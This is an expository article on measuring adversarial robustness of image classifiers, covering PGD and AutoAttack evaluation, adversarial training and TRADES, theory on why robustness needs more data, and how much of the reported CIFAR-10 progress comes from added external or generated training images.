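# Fair comparison in adversarial-robustness studies when the compared models are trained on different amounts of data

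## What is measured when two image classifiers are compared for robustness?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its adversarial robustness is the degree to which its labels stay correct when someone slightly alters the picture to cause an error. If the alteration stays within a stated limit and causes an error, the altered picture is called an adversarial example. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice, and ordinary training gives almost no protection against it. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) lists a normally trained network that labels 96.0% of unaltered test images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones.

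Researchers have proposed many ways to train more robust classifiers, and they usually rank the results by a single percentage. That percentage depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, how well the attack searches, and everything that went into training the network.

### The threat model and the two accuracies

The threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make. An image can be written as a list $x$ of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. A 32×32 colour picture has 3,072 of them. The attacker adds a list of changes $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$, and the result must still be a valid image. In the most common threat model, no entry of $\delta$ may exceed a limit $\epsilon$ in size, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon = 8/255$ lets the attacker raise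 or lower all 3,072 values at once by up to eight levels each. Another common model, the $\ell_2$ model, limits the overall Euclidean length of $\delta$ and so permits a large change to a few pixels.

The limits on how much an attack may change an image are conventions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, describe a public leaderboard that uses 8/255 for small images and 4/255 for the larger images in ImageNet, values small enough that the true label should not change. They also acknowledge that resisting such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The choice of limit can greatly affect measured accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked one classifier at both limits and measured 47.97% accuracy at 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255.

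Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, and a classifier that outputs the label $c(x)$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\left[c(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right],$$

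where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum makes this a worst case: a single successful $\delta$ turns an image's contribution to zero, however many others fail.

An attacker is always allowed to leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) expresses robust error as the sum of the error on unaltered images and a "boundary error", the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. Two classifiers can therefore have the same robust accuracy of 55% but different clean accuracies and boundary errors. One may have a clean accuracy of 85% and lose 30 points to the attacker, while the other has a clean accuracy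 of 75% and loses 20.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Nobody can evaluate the formula by trying every change the attacker could make to an image. Even if the attacker may only use whole brightness levels, each of the 3,072 values has 17 options, and the number of combinations has about 3,780 digits. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and output zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and easy to check, but with $n$ units a straightforward solver may have to go through $2^n$ on-off patterns. They proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their solver handled networks of 300 ReLU units, whereas the classifiers in robustness studies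 have tens or hundreds of millions of adjustable weights.

Researchers estimate robust accuracy with an attack, which searches for one harmful $\delta$ per image. If the attack finds one, the image is certainly not robust. If it finds none, the image counts as robust, even though the search may have been too weak. The measured figure is thus an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. Zhang and colleagues measured 56.61% for their main network with a 20-step attack and 56.43% with a 1,000-step attack of the same kind. Croce and Hein later attacked the same network with a mixture of methods, which lowered the upper bound to 53.08%.

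Certification methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave them out of the leaderboard because this bound is often far below the true value.

### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form popularized by *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). It requires full access to the network and uses the loss $L$, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the true label.

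1. Pick a random starting change $\delta$ inside the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each colour value the direction that makes the loss grow.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project: pull any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the label is now wrong.

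In one line, with $f(x)$ for the network's output probabilities and $\Pi_\Delta$ for the projection,

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\Delta\left(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_\delta L\big(f(x+\delta^{(k)}),\,y\big)\right).$$

The attack increases the loss, and the "descent" in its name refers to decreasing the negative of the loss. For example, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2, a colour value of 100 on the 0–255 scale can range from 92 to 108. If the attack starts it at 97 and the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection reduces it to 108.

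Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. This was somewhat too optimistic, because PGD can stall for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness, such as a badly chosen step size.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled in response, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

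- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss. This is PGD with a momentum term and a step size that halves when progress slows.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted "difference of logits ratio" loss, which does not change when all the network's raw scores are rescaled. It aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- Targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error, where PGD looks for the most harmful change of a permitted size.
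- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench runs this test on every model on its main leaderboards, independently of the people who submitted the model.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

PGD is also the core of the main defence. Adversarial training fits a classifier to adversarial examples that the training program generates as it goes along. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation over a maximisation:

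$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss on the attacked images. In practice, the program takes a batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD on each, and updates the weights as if the altered images were the training data. It then repeats this with the next batch, computing the attack afresh because the network has changed. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this takes at least ten times as much computation as normal training. For the 2017 recipe, they list a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% (measured with PGD), compared with 96.0% and 0.0% for normal training.

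TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, replaces the loss with

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta} D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big),$$

where the first term rewards the right label on the unaltered image, the second penalises the largest shift in the output probabilities that an attacker can cause (with $D$ measuring the shift), and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second against the first. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 took their network from 88.64% to 84.92% clean accuracy and from 49.14% to 56.61% under 20-step PGD, with the training images and the architecture unchanged.

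### Datasets, networks and added data

Most of the comparisons use three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), so one percentage point on it is 100 test images. CIFAR-100 has the same numbers of images but 100 classes, with only 500 training images in each. ImageNet lists 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes for the subset that researchers normally use, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives between 732 and 1,300 per class.

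The networks compared on CIFAR are very often WideResNets, which *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced. A WRN-$n$-$k$ has $n$ convolutional layers and is $k$ times as wide as the original thin design. The number of weights grows roughly in proportion to depth and to the square of width. WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million weights, and WRN-70-16, the largest network trained in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020), has 267 million.

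The training set that comes with a benchmark need not be all that a network learns from. Authors add data in three ways.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 external images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The new images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. These images had no usable labels, so the researchers trained a non-robust classifier on the original 50,000 and used it to assign pseudo-labels to the rest. They then trained the robust network on all 550,000.

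**Generated images.** *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained generative models on the original training set alone and added the generated images to that set. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) took a similar approach with a newer diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over a series of steps.

In pretraining, a network is trained on the extra images first. Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially trained a network on ImageNet, shrunk to 32×32 pixels, and then tuned it on CIFAR-10 for just five epochs (passes through the training set). Its robust accuracy was 57.4%, against 45.8% without pretraining, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Describing the network only as "tuned on CIFAR-10" leaves out more than a million training images.

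### What a gain can consist of

When a new model scores higher for robustness than an old one, the gain can come from the training method, the architecture, the data, the training budget (the number of images processed, counting repeats, and the computation used) or the attack used to measure robustness. A confound is a second difference between two models that could also explain their difference in robustness.

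Careful studies can also have confounds. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 ten times on CIFAR-10 alone and ten times with 500,000 external images added, using plain adversarial training throughout. Average robust accuracy was 50.80% in the first setting and 58.41% in the second, with a spread of about a quarter of a point in each, so the gap is not due to chance. But the second setting also processed about twice as many images, counting repeats. The first used 78,000 steps with batches of 128, or about 10 million images, and the second used 19,500 steps with batches of 1,024, or about 20 million. The added data probably account for most of the gap, because the networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached their best validation score before training ended, and more passes over the same images would be unlikely to add seven points. That is an inference from the training record, though,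 and cannot be established from the two averages alone.

In an invented example, model A is a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and it scores 53% under AutoAttack. Model B has the same architecture and processed the same number of images in training, but it was trained with a new loss on 550,000 distinct images. It scores 59% under the same attack, and the paper attributes the six-point gain to the new loss. The two scores can't show whether the new loss helped, because no model was trained with TRADES on the 550,000 images. If such a model scored 54%, the new loss would account for five of the six points. If it scored 59%, the new loss would have added nothing, and if it scored 61%, the new loss would have lowered the score by two points.

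## Why does robustness depend so much on the amount of training data?

A training set large enough for classifying unaltered images can be far too small for classifying attacked ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) saw this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* when they adversarially trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The network correctly labelled nearly all of the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images, compared with about 87% of the unaltered test images. So it had the capacity to be robust, but its robustness didn't carry over to new images. To find out whether a better training method could close such a gap, the researchers analysed a mathematical model simple enough for proofs.

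### The Gaussian model

The model has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, equal to $y\mu$ plus random noise, where $\mu$ is a fixed list that the learner doesn't know. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every entry. An obvious way to learn $\mu$ is to flip the sign of the examples from class $-1$ and average everything:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i .$$

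The classifier then labels a new $x$ by the sign of the score $\sum_j \hat\theta_j x_j$. The attacker may shift every entry of $x$ by up to $\epsilon$, as in the pixel attacks on images.

Schmidt and colleagues set the noise so that a single example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Carmon and colleagues rescaled the model so that this starting number becomes a parameter $n_0$, with $\|\mu\|^2=d$ and $\sigma^2=\sqrt{n_0 d}$. They proved that, once $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is large enough, $n_0$ examples bring the average error on unaltered inputs down to one third or less, and

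$$n \;\ge\; n_0\cdot 4\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

examples bring the average error under attack down to 0.1% or less.

If $d=1{,}000{,}000$ (about the number of colour values in a 577×577 picture), $n_0=100$ and $\epsilon=0.4$, then $\sqrt{d/n_0}=100$ and $4\times0.16\times100=64$, so the bound is $64\times100=6{,}400$ examples instead of 100.

A robust classifier needs the extra examples because small errors in its million weights add up under attack. Suppose that every entry of $\mu$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The noise has a standard deviation of 100, so each entry of $x$ is weak evidence of the class on its own, and the classifier has to combine all of them. After 100 examples, each weight $\hat\theta_j$ is the true $\pm1$ plus an estimation error of typical size 10. These errors do limited harm on unaltered inputs, because the noise in $x$ raises the score about as often as it lowers it. The score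 in favour of the right class averages 1.0 million with a standard deviation of 1.0 million, so it has the wrong sign about 16% of the time.

An attacker shifts each entry by 0.4 against the sign of its weight, so every shift lowers the score and none cancel out. The total reduction is $\epsilon\sum_j|\hat\theta_j|$. The average weight has a size of about 8, nearly all of it estimation error, so the attack subtracts 3.2 million from a score that averages 1 million. With 6,400 training examples, the typical estimation error falls to 1.25 and the attack lowers the score by only 0.52 million. The average score under attack is then 0.48 million, which is three standard deviations above zero.

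Carmon and colleagues give closed formulas for both error rates. For this example they work out roughly as follows:

| Training examples | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 99% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 89% |
| 1,600 | 0.01% | 30% |
| 6,400 | under 0.0001% | 0.14% |

At 1,600 examples, anyone looking only at clean accuracy would think the problem solved. (The 0.14% narrowly misses the promised 0.1% because the guarantee needs $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ to exceed a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Here it is only 16.)

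### Can a better algorithm avoid the cost?

Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound that covers every learning algorithm, linear or not, however much computation it uses. Given $n$ examples, there is a best guess at $\mu$. If every entry of that guess is smaller than $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract the whole guess from inputs of class $+1$ and add it to inputs of class $-1$. To anyone who has seen only those $n$ examples, the two classes now look alike, and no classifier can do much better than a coin toss. In the notation of Carmon and colleagues, this happens whenever

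$$n \;\le\; n_0\cdot\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}}{8\ln d}.$$

Apart from constants and the logarithm, this lower bound grows at the same rate as the sufficient number of examples. In the worked example, though, it is about 14 examples, fewer than the 100 needed for clean accuracy, so it doesn't show that robustness requires more data. With $n_0$ and $\epsilon$ held fixed, the bound exceeds 100, and so guarantees a gap for every algorithm, only when $d$ exceeds about 80 million. The table therefore applies only to averaging, and a better algorithm might need fewer than 6,400 examples.

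The gap also depends on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every entry is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the example's class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each entry to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is enough. They tried a similar thresholding layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly pure black and white. It greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness there, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

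They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and kept the best result from several settings at each subset size. The networks needed far more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew.

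### Images matter more than labels

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as Zhang and colleagues had. Only the accuracy part involves the true labels, so unlabelled images are enough to train for stability, which is what the second term in the TRADES loss does.

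Carmon and colleagues proved that unlabelled examples can close the gap in the Gaussian model. Their procedure computes the averaging classifier from $n_0$ labelled examples, uses it to assign pseudo-labels to the unlabelled ones, and averages those in turn. With

$$\tilde n \;\ge\; n_0\cdot 288\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

unlabelled examples, the error under attack is again at most 0.1%, under a similar condition on $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$. The required number grows exactly as before, with a constant 72 times as large, and the number of labels stays at $n_0$.

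For the worked example, the formula gives 460,800 unlabelled examples, which is a very conservative estimate. Each wrong pseudo-label only cancels the contribution of a correct one, so if 16% are wrong, the signal in the average falls to 68% of its full strength. Making up for this takes about $1/0.68^2\approx2.2$ times as many examples as correct labels would require, or roughly 14,000.

Carmon and colleagues tested the idea on real images from SVHN, which has a core set of 73,000 training images and an extra set of 531,000 easier ones. Both sets are labelled, so the researchers could hide the extra labels and measure how much robust accuracy fell. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with the core set alone, 86.0% with the extra images and pseudo-labels, and 86.4% with the extra images and their true labels. Adding the pseudo-labelled images therefore raised robust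 accuracy by 10.7 points, and using their true labels raised it by another 0.4. Every run took 98,000 steps with batches of 128, so training budget can't explain the difference. However, the pseudo-labels were unusually accurate, with only 1.6% of them wrong.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, ran a harder test on CIFAR-10. With 4,000 labelled images, robust accuracy was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 more images without labels raised it to 54.1%, and adding the same images with labels raised it to 55.5%. The unlabelled images therefore produced 94% of the gain from labelled ones, slightly less than the "over 95%" in the abstract. The 20-step attack was fairly weak, so all three accuracies are probably too high, but a stronger attack would be unlikely to change their order.

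Uesato and colleagues also replaced some of the pseudo-labels with random wrong ones. Robust accuracy hardly changed until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, and at 50% it had dropped by less than 10 points. Errors from a poorly trained labelling network, which tend to be systematic, had little effect up to an error rate of about 23%. In ordinary training, by contrast, clean accuracy fell by 0.78 points for each added point of systematic label error.

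Despite these results, some images must still be labelled to train a decent pseudo-labeller. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Carmon and colleagues, about 8,000 labels were enough to match a network trained on all 50,000. That figure slightly understates the method's reliance on labels, because the classifier that selected the 500,000 extra images was trained on every CIFAR-10 label.

### Robust overfitting

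The data shortage also becomes visible during training. Ordinary training can usually continue indefinitely without harming test accuracy, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that prolonged adversarial training can reduce robustness on test data. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. At the $\ell_\infty$ limits they used, robust accuracy fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN, from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet.

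This looks much like the Gaussian example, in which estimation errors that barely affect accuracy on clean inputs greatly reduce it under attack. Carmon and colleagues saw a similar difference between clean and robust accuracy during training. When they used only CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, robust accuracy declined towards the end while clean accuracy kept improving. When they added 500,000 images, robust accuracy no longer declined.

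Rice and colleagues tested the usual remedies for overfitting on a smaller network. Penalising large weights, masking patches of the images and blending pairs of images did not improve significantly on early stopping alone, which gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Wider networks were more robust overall but also overfitted. Only the 500,000 pseudo-labelled images clearly helped, raising the best robust accuracy to 59.8% without severe overfitting. However, accuracy with these images varied widely from one training pass to the next, so the average over the last few passes was no better than with early stopping alone.

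Overfitting of this kind may account for part of the SVHN result. Training ran for a fixed number of steps, so it used each image about 170 times with 73,000 images and about 21 times with all 604,000. Early stopping might therefore have prevented some of the 10.7-point difference.

The size of the permitted change also matters. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows training curves on CIFAR-10 at four limits, with mild overfitting at 2/255 and more severe overfitting at the larger limits. A shortage of data would produce this pattern, since the number of examples required in the Gaussian model grows with $\epsilon^2$. But the mechanism is still disputed. Rice and colleagues concluded that neither classical statistics nor current deep-learning theory fully explained their results, and later researchers have proposed explanations based on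 label noise, the losses on particular training examples, and features shared between classes. There is good evidence that more images reduce robust overfitting, but it is less clear why the decline in robustness starts when it does.

Recent theory ties overfitting to the amount of data more directly. *Does Order Matter* (2026) proves that overfitting to clean data creates a gap between robust error on the training set and robust error on new data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies a simplified vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches. Such a network can overfit and still be robust to new inputs, but only if the number of training examples times the square of the signal-to-noise ratio is large enough. The paper's experiments used between 2 and 22 synthetic examples, so they confirm the mathematics but provide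 little evidence about photographs.

### Limits of the theory, and cases in which more data hurts

The Gaussian model can't predict how many images CIFAR-10 would need. Its gap appears only when $d$ is much larger than $n_0/\epsilon^4$. With the values of $n_0$ and $\epsilon$ used above, $n_0/\epsilon^4$ is about 3,900, which is more than the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. Photographs also don't form two bell curves. The model shows that a large gap is possible even in a very simple problem, but evidence that real images behave similarly has to come from experiments.

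*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors. This is compatible with the Gaussian result because the theorem is about PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which measures the number of examples needed for the hardest possible distribution of data. For linear classifiers in a million dimensions, that number is on the order of a million even without an attacker. The Gaussian data are far easier, and both 100 and 6,400 examples are well below that number.

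The theorem also concerns the best possible learning rule, which may not be the one people use. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the usual recipe, minimising the worst-case loss on the training set, can take arbitrarily many more examples than ordinary learning. It also gives an example in which the extra data is no longer needed if the classifier may fail on a small share of the permitted changes, so much of the extra data there is needed only to handle the very worst case.

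*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) proves that more data can make an adversarially trained classifier worse. The proof uses a Gaussian model like the one above, with a linear loss and a cap on the size of each weight. Against a weak attacker, the test loss falls with every added example. Against a medium-strength attacker, it falls, rises and falls again as the training set grows, and against a strong attacker it eventually starts rising and keeps rising.

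A single feature illustrates the reason. Robust training gives the feature a nonzero weight only if its average in the training set, with signs flipped for class $-1$, is larger than $\epsilon$ in absolute value. If the true mean is smaller than $\epsilon$, the average in a small training set may still exceed $\epsilon$ by chance, and the classifier then uses the feature, which is informative on unaltered inputs. In a large training set, the average is close to the true mean, so the weight goes to zero. Dropping the feature is the right decision against an attacker, but it increases the loss on unaltered inputs. That is the loss that rises in these theorems, so they are not evidence that more data lowers robust accuracy. For robust error, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) finds that more data always helps a linear classifier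 if its training settings are tuned optimally.

Robust accuracy fell with more data in one experiment on real images. Uesato and colleagues added web pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images to CIFAR-10 and trained the same architecture each time. When they increased the number of added images from 200,000 to 500,000, robust accuracy under their strongest attack fell from 53.35% to 48.99%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.85% to 78.34%. They attributed both drops to the many pictures in the larger set that belong to none of the ten classes.

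That explanation is plausible but perhaps incomplete. Carmon and colleagues mixed irrelevant images into their 500,000 and found that adversarial training still gained noticeably when half of the images were irrelevant. When all of them were irrelevant, it gained almost nothing but did not get worse. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) even describes settings in which unlabelled data from outside the task's domain helped more than data from inside it. Uesato and colleagues themselves mention another possible cause: with the larger training sets, their networks had low robust accuracy even on their training images. A deeper network trained with the 200,000 added images reached 56.30%.

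## How much of the reported progress on CIFAR-10 comes from more data?

In 2020, Gowal and colleagues set two records on CIFAR-10. Their best network reached 57.20% robust accuracy when they trained it on the original 50,000 images, and 65.88% when they added images from 80 Million Tiny Images. All the figures below are for changes of up to 8/255.

| | CIFAR-10 only | With external images |
|---|---|---|
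| Earlier record | 53.74% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues' best network | 57.20% | 65.88% |

### Splitting one gain between method and data

Someone who compares 65.88% with 53.74% and credits the training method would report a gain of 12.14 points. The other two numbers make it possible to divide that gain, but there are two ways of doing so. One can change the method first and then add the images, or add the images first and then change the method:

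$$12.14 \;=\; \underbrace{3.46}_{\text{method}} + \underbrace{8.68}_{\text{data}} \;=\; \underbrace{5.79}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{6.35}_{\text{method}}$$

"Method" here means everything except the added images, including network size. Data accounts for 71% of the gain in the first split and 48% in the second, so whether data or method contributed more depends on the split.

The order matters because the two effects are not additive. External images account for a gap of 5.79 points between the old records and 8.68 points between the new ones. The extra 2.89 points appear only when the new method and the external images are combined, and in each split they count toward whichever change comes second. Averaging the two splits gives 7.2 points for data and 4.9 for method, but dividing the 2.89 points equally is only a convention.

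The second split also isolates the effect of data less well. Its data step, from 53.74% to 59.53%, compares records set with different methods and networks. The first record used a WRN-34-20, with 186 million weights, trained with a technique called hypersphere embedding. The second used Carmon and colleagues' WRN-28-10, which has about a fifth as many weights and was trained with a version of TRADES. The 5.79-point gain therefore cannot be attributed to data alone. In the first split, the data step compares two WRN-70-16 networks with the same loss, activation function and use of weight averaging (testing a running average of the network's weights instead of their final values).

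Most of the 2.89 points come from network size. Gowal and colleagues also trained networks as large as those of the earlier record holders. At equal size, their recipe gained nearly as much without external images (3.12 points) as with them (3.27 points). Moving up to WRN-70-16 then added only 0.34 points without external images, where the network was already large, but 3.08 points with them. So about half of the 6.35 points credited to method in the second split come from a bigger network. Another 0.8 points or so come from a change of data, because the record network used a newly collected set of external images. With Carmon and colleagues' set, it reached 65.06%.

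A cleaner split uses one architecture throughout. With plain adversarial training, WRN-28-10 averaged 50.80% robust accuracy over ten runs without external images and 58.41% with them. When Gowal and colleagues added TRADES, weight averaging and a smoother activation function called SiLU, the same architecture reached 62.76% with external images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reports an average of 54.44% for ten such networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. All four figures come from a mixture of attacks that gives almost the same results as AutoAttack. Data accounts for about two thirds of the total gain of 11.96 points, contributing 7.61 points if it is added before the other changes and 8.32 if it is added after them.

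### Do the external images explain the gap, or the longer training?

Even the pair of ten-run averages differs in training budget: the networks with external images processed twice as many images as the others, in larger batches. Gowal and colleagues varied the length of training and the batch size separately, which makes it possible to compare networks with one or the other held equal:

| Held equal | CIFAR-10 only | With external images | Gain |
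|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (default settings) | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.61 |
| 5 million images processed | 49.89% | 53.20% | 3.31 |
| 10 million images processed | 50.80% | 57.37% | 6.57 |
| 20 million images processed | 50.16% | 58.41% | 8.25 |
| Batches of 128 | 50.80% | 56.71% | 5.91 |
| Batches of 1,024 | 50.60% | 58.41% | 7.81 |

When the training budget was doubled, the robust accuracy of the networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone fell by 0.64 points. The unequal budget therefore can't explain the gap between them and the networks trained with extra data, but the budget does affect the gap's size. After 5 million images the gap was only 3.3 points, because the networks with extra data had not yet trained long enough to benefit from it. Outside the default settings, each figure comes from the better of just two runs, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

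The gain from external images also hardly depended on network size. Across twelve WideResNets, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-46-20, it ranged from 7.3 to 8.5 points and averaged 7.9. Going from the smallest network to the largest added 2.4 points without external images and 2.7 with them. The smallest network with external images beat the largest one without them by five points.

Robust accuracy depends on which external images are added and how they are mixed with the original ones, as well as on how many there are. Gowal and colleagues repeated Carmon and colleagues' procedure for selecting 500,000 images but used a different classifier, and robust accuracy rose from 58.41% to 59.12%. It was 57.29% with 200,000 images and 58.89% with a million. Like Uesato and colleagues, they attributed the slight drop beyond half a million to irrelevant images in the larger set. Using seven external images for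 every three original ones in each batch, instead of equal numbers, added 0.95 points, and many papers present gains of this size as the contribution of a new loss.

### Results by architecture

Since 2021, most of the added images have come from generative models. The next table lists results for the two most common architectures. DDPM is an early diffusion model, and EDM is a newer one. "Images processed" counts an image each time it is used in training.

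| Added images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.44% | 57.14% | 10–20 million |
| 1 million from DDPM | 60.73% | 63.58% | 20 million |
| External images | 62.76% | 65.87% | 20 million |
| 100 million from DDPM | 63.38% | 66.10% | 100 million |
| 20 million (WRN-28-10) or 50 million (WRN-70-16) from EDM | 67.31% | 70.69% | 120 or 100 million |

The DDPM results come from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also reports the 6.29-point gain from the first million images on WRN-28-10. The results with external images come from Gowal and colleagues, and the EDM results come from Wang and colleagues.

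Robust accuracy rises by about 13 points from the top row to the bottom row for both architectures. The larger one has more than seven times as many weights, but its lead within a row is only 2.7 to 3.4 points. If a paper compared a WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images to a WRN-70-16 trained without them, the smaller network would be 3.6 points ahead. Even a ResNet-18, which is much smaller than either, reached 58.50% with 100 million DDPM images, beating the WRN-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

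However, the rows differ in more than their added images. Between the two DDPM rows, the number of generated images grew 100-fold, but training also became five times as long. The EDM row also differs in several ways. Wang and colleagues generated images of a chosen class, so they no longer needed a classifier to assign pseudo-labels. They also used label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the given label. In a separate test, smoothing accounted for about half a point.

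One of their intermediate results helps to separate these changes. With one million EDM images and 20 million images processed during training, their WRN-28-10 reached 63.35%, which is 2.62 points more than with one million DDPM images and practically the same as with 100 million DDPM images. Most of that gain probably comes from the newer generator, and the rest from the labels and the smoothing. The remaining 3.96 points, from 63.35% to 67.31%, came with 20 times as many generated images, six times as much training and larger batches.

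### How many generated images are enough?

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images while keeping the amount of training fixed. Each WRN-28-10 processed 20 million images in batches of 512. Of the results here, this comparison comes closest to measuring the effect of data directly. "Best" is the robust accuracy of the checkpoint that scored highest on separate validation images, and "last" is the robust accuracy at the end of training.

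| Generated images | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first million generated images added 9.0 points of robust accuracy, and the next 49 million added 1.2. Without generated images, robust overfitting lowered the network's robust accuracy by 9 points by the end of training. With 500,000 generated images, this overfitting had disappeared. The measured gain therefore depends on whether the baseline's training was stopped early. A study that compared only the final networks would measure a gain of 19 points from 50 million generated images instead of 10.

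Wang and colleagues attributed the levelling-off to the network's limited capacity, but the training budget must also be part of the reason. Generated images made up 80% of each batch in the runs that had more than a million of them, so a network that processed 20 million images was trained on at most 16 million generated ones. In the last row, at least 34 million of the 50 million generated images were never used, so that run is in effect a repeat of the one above it. With one million generated images, the network was trained on each about 14 times.

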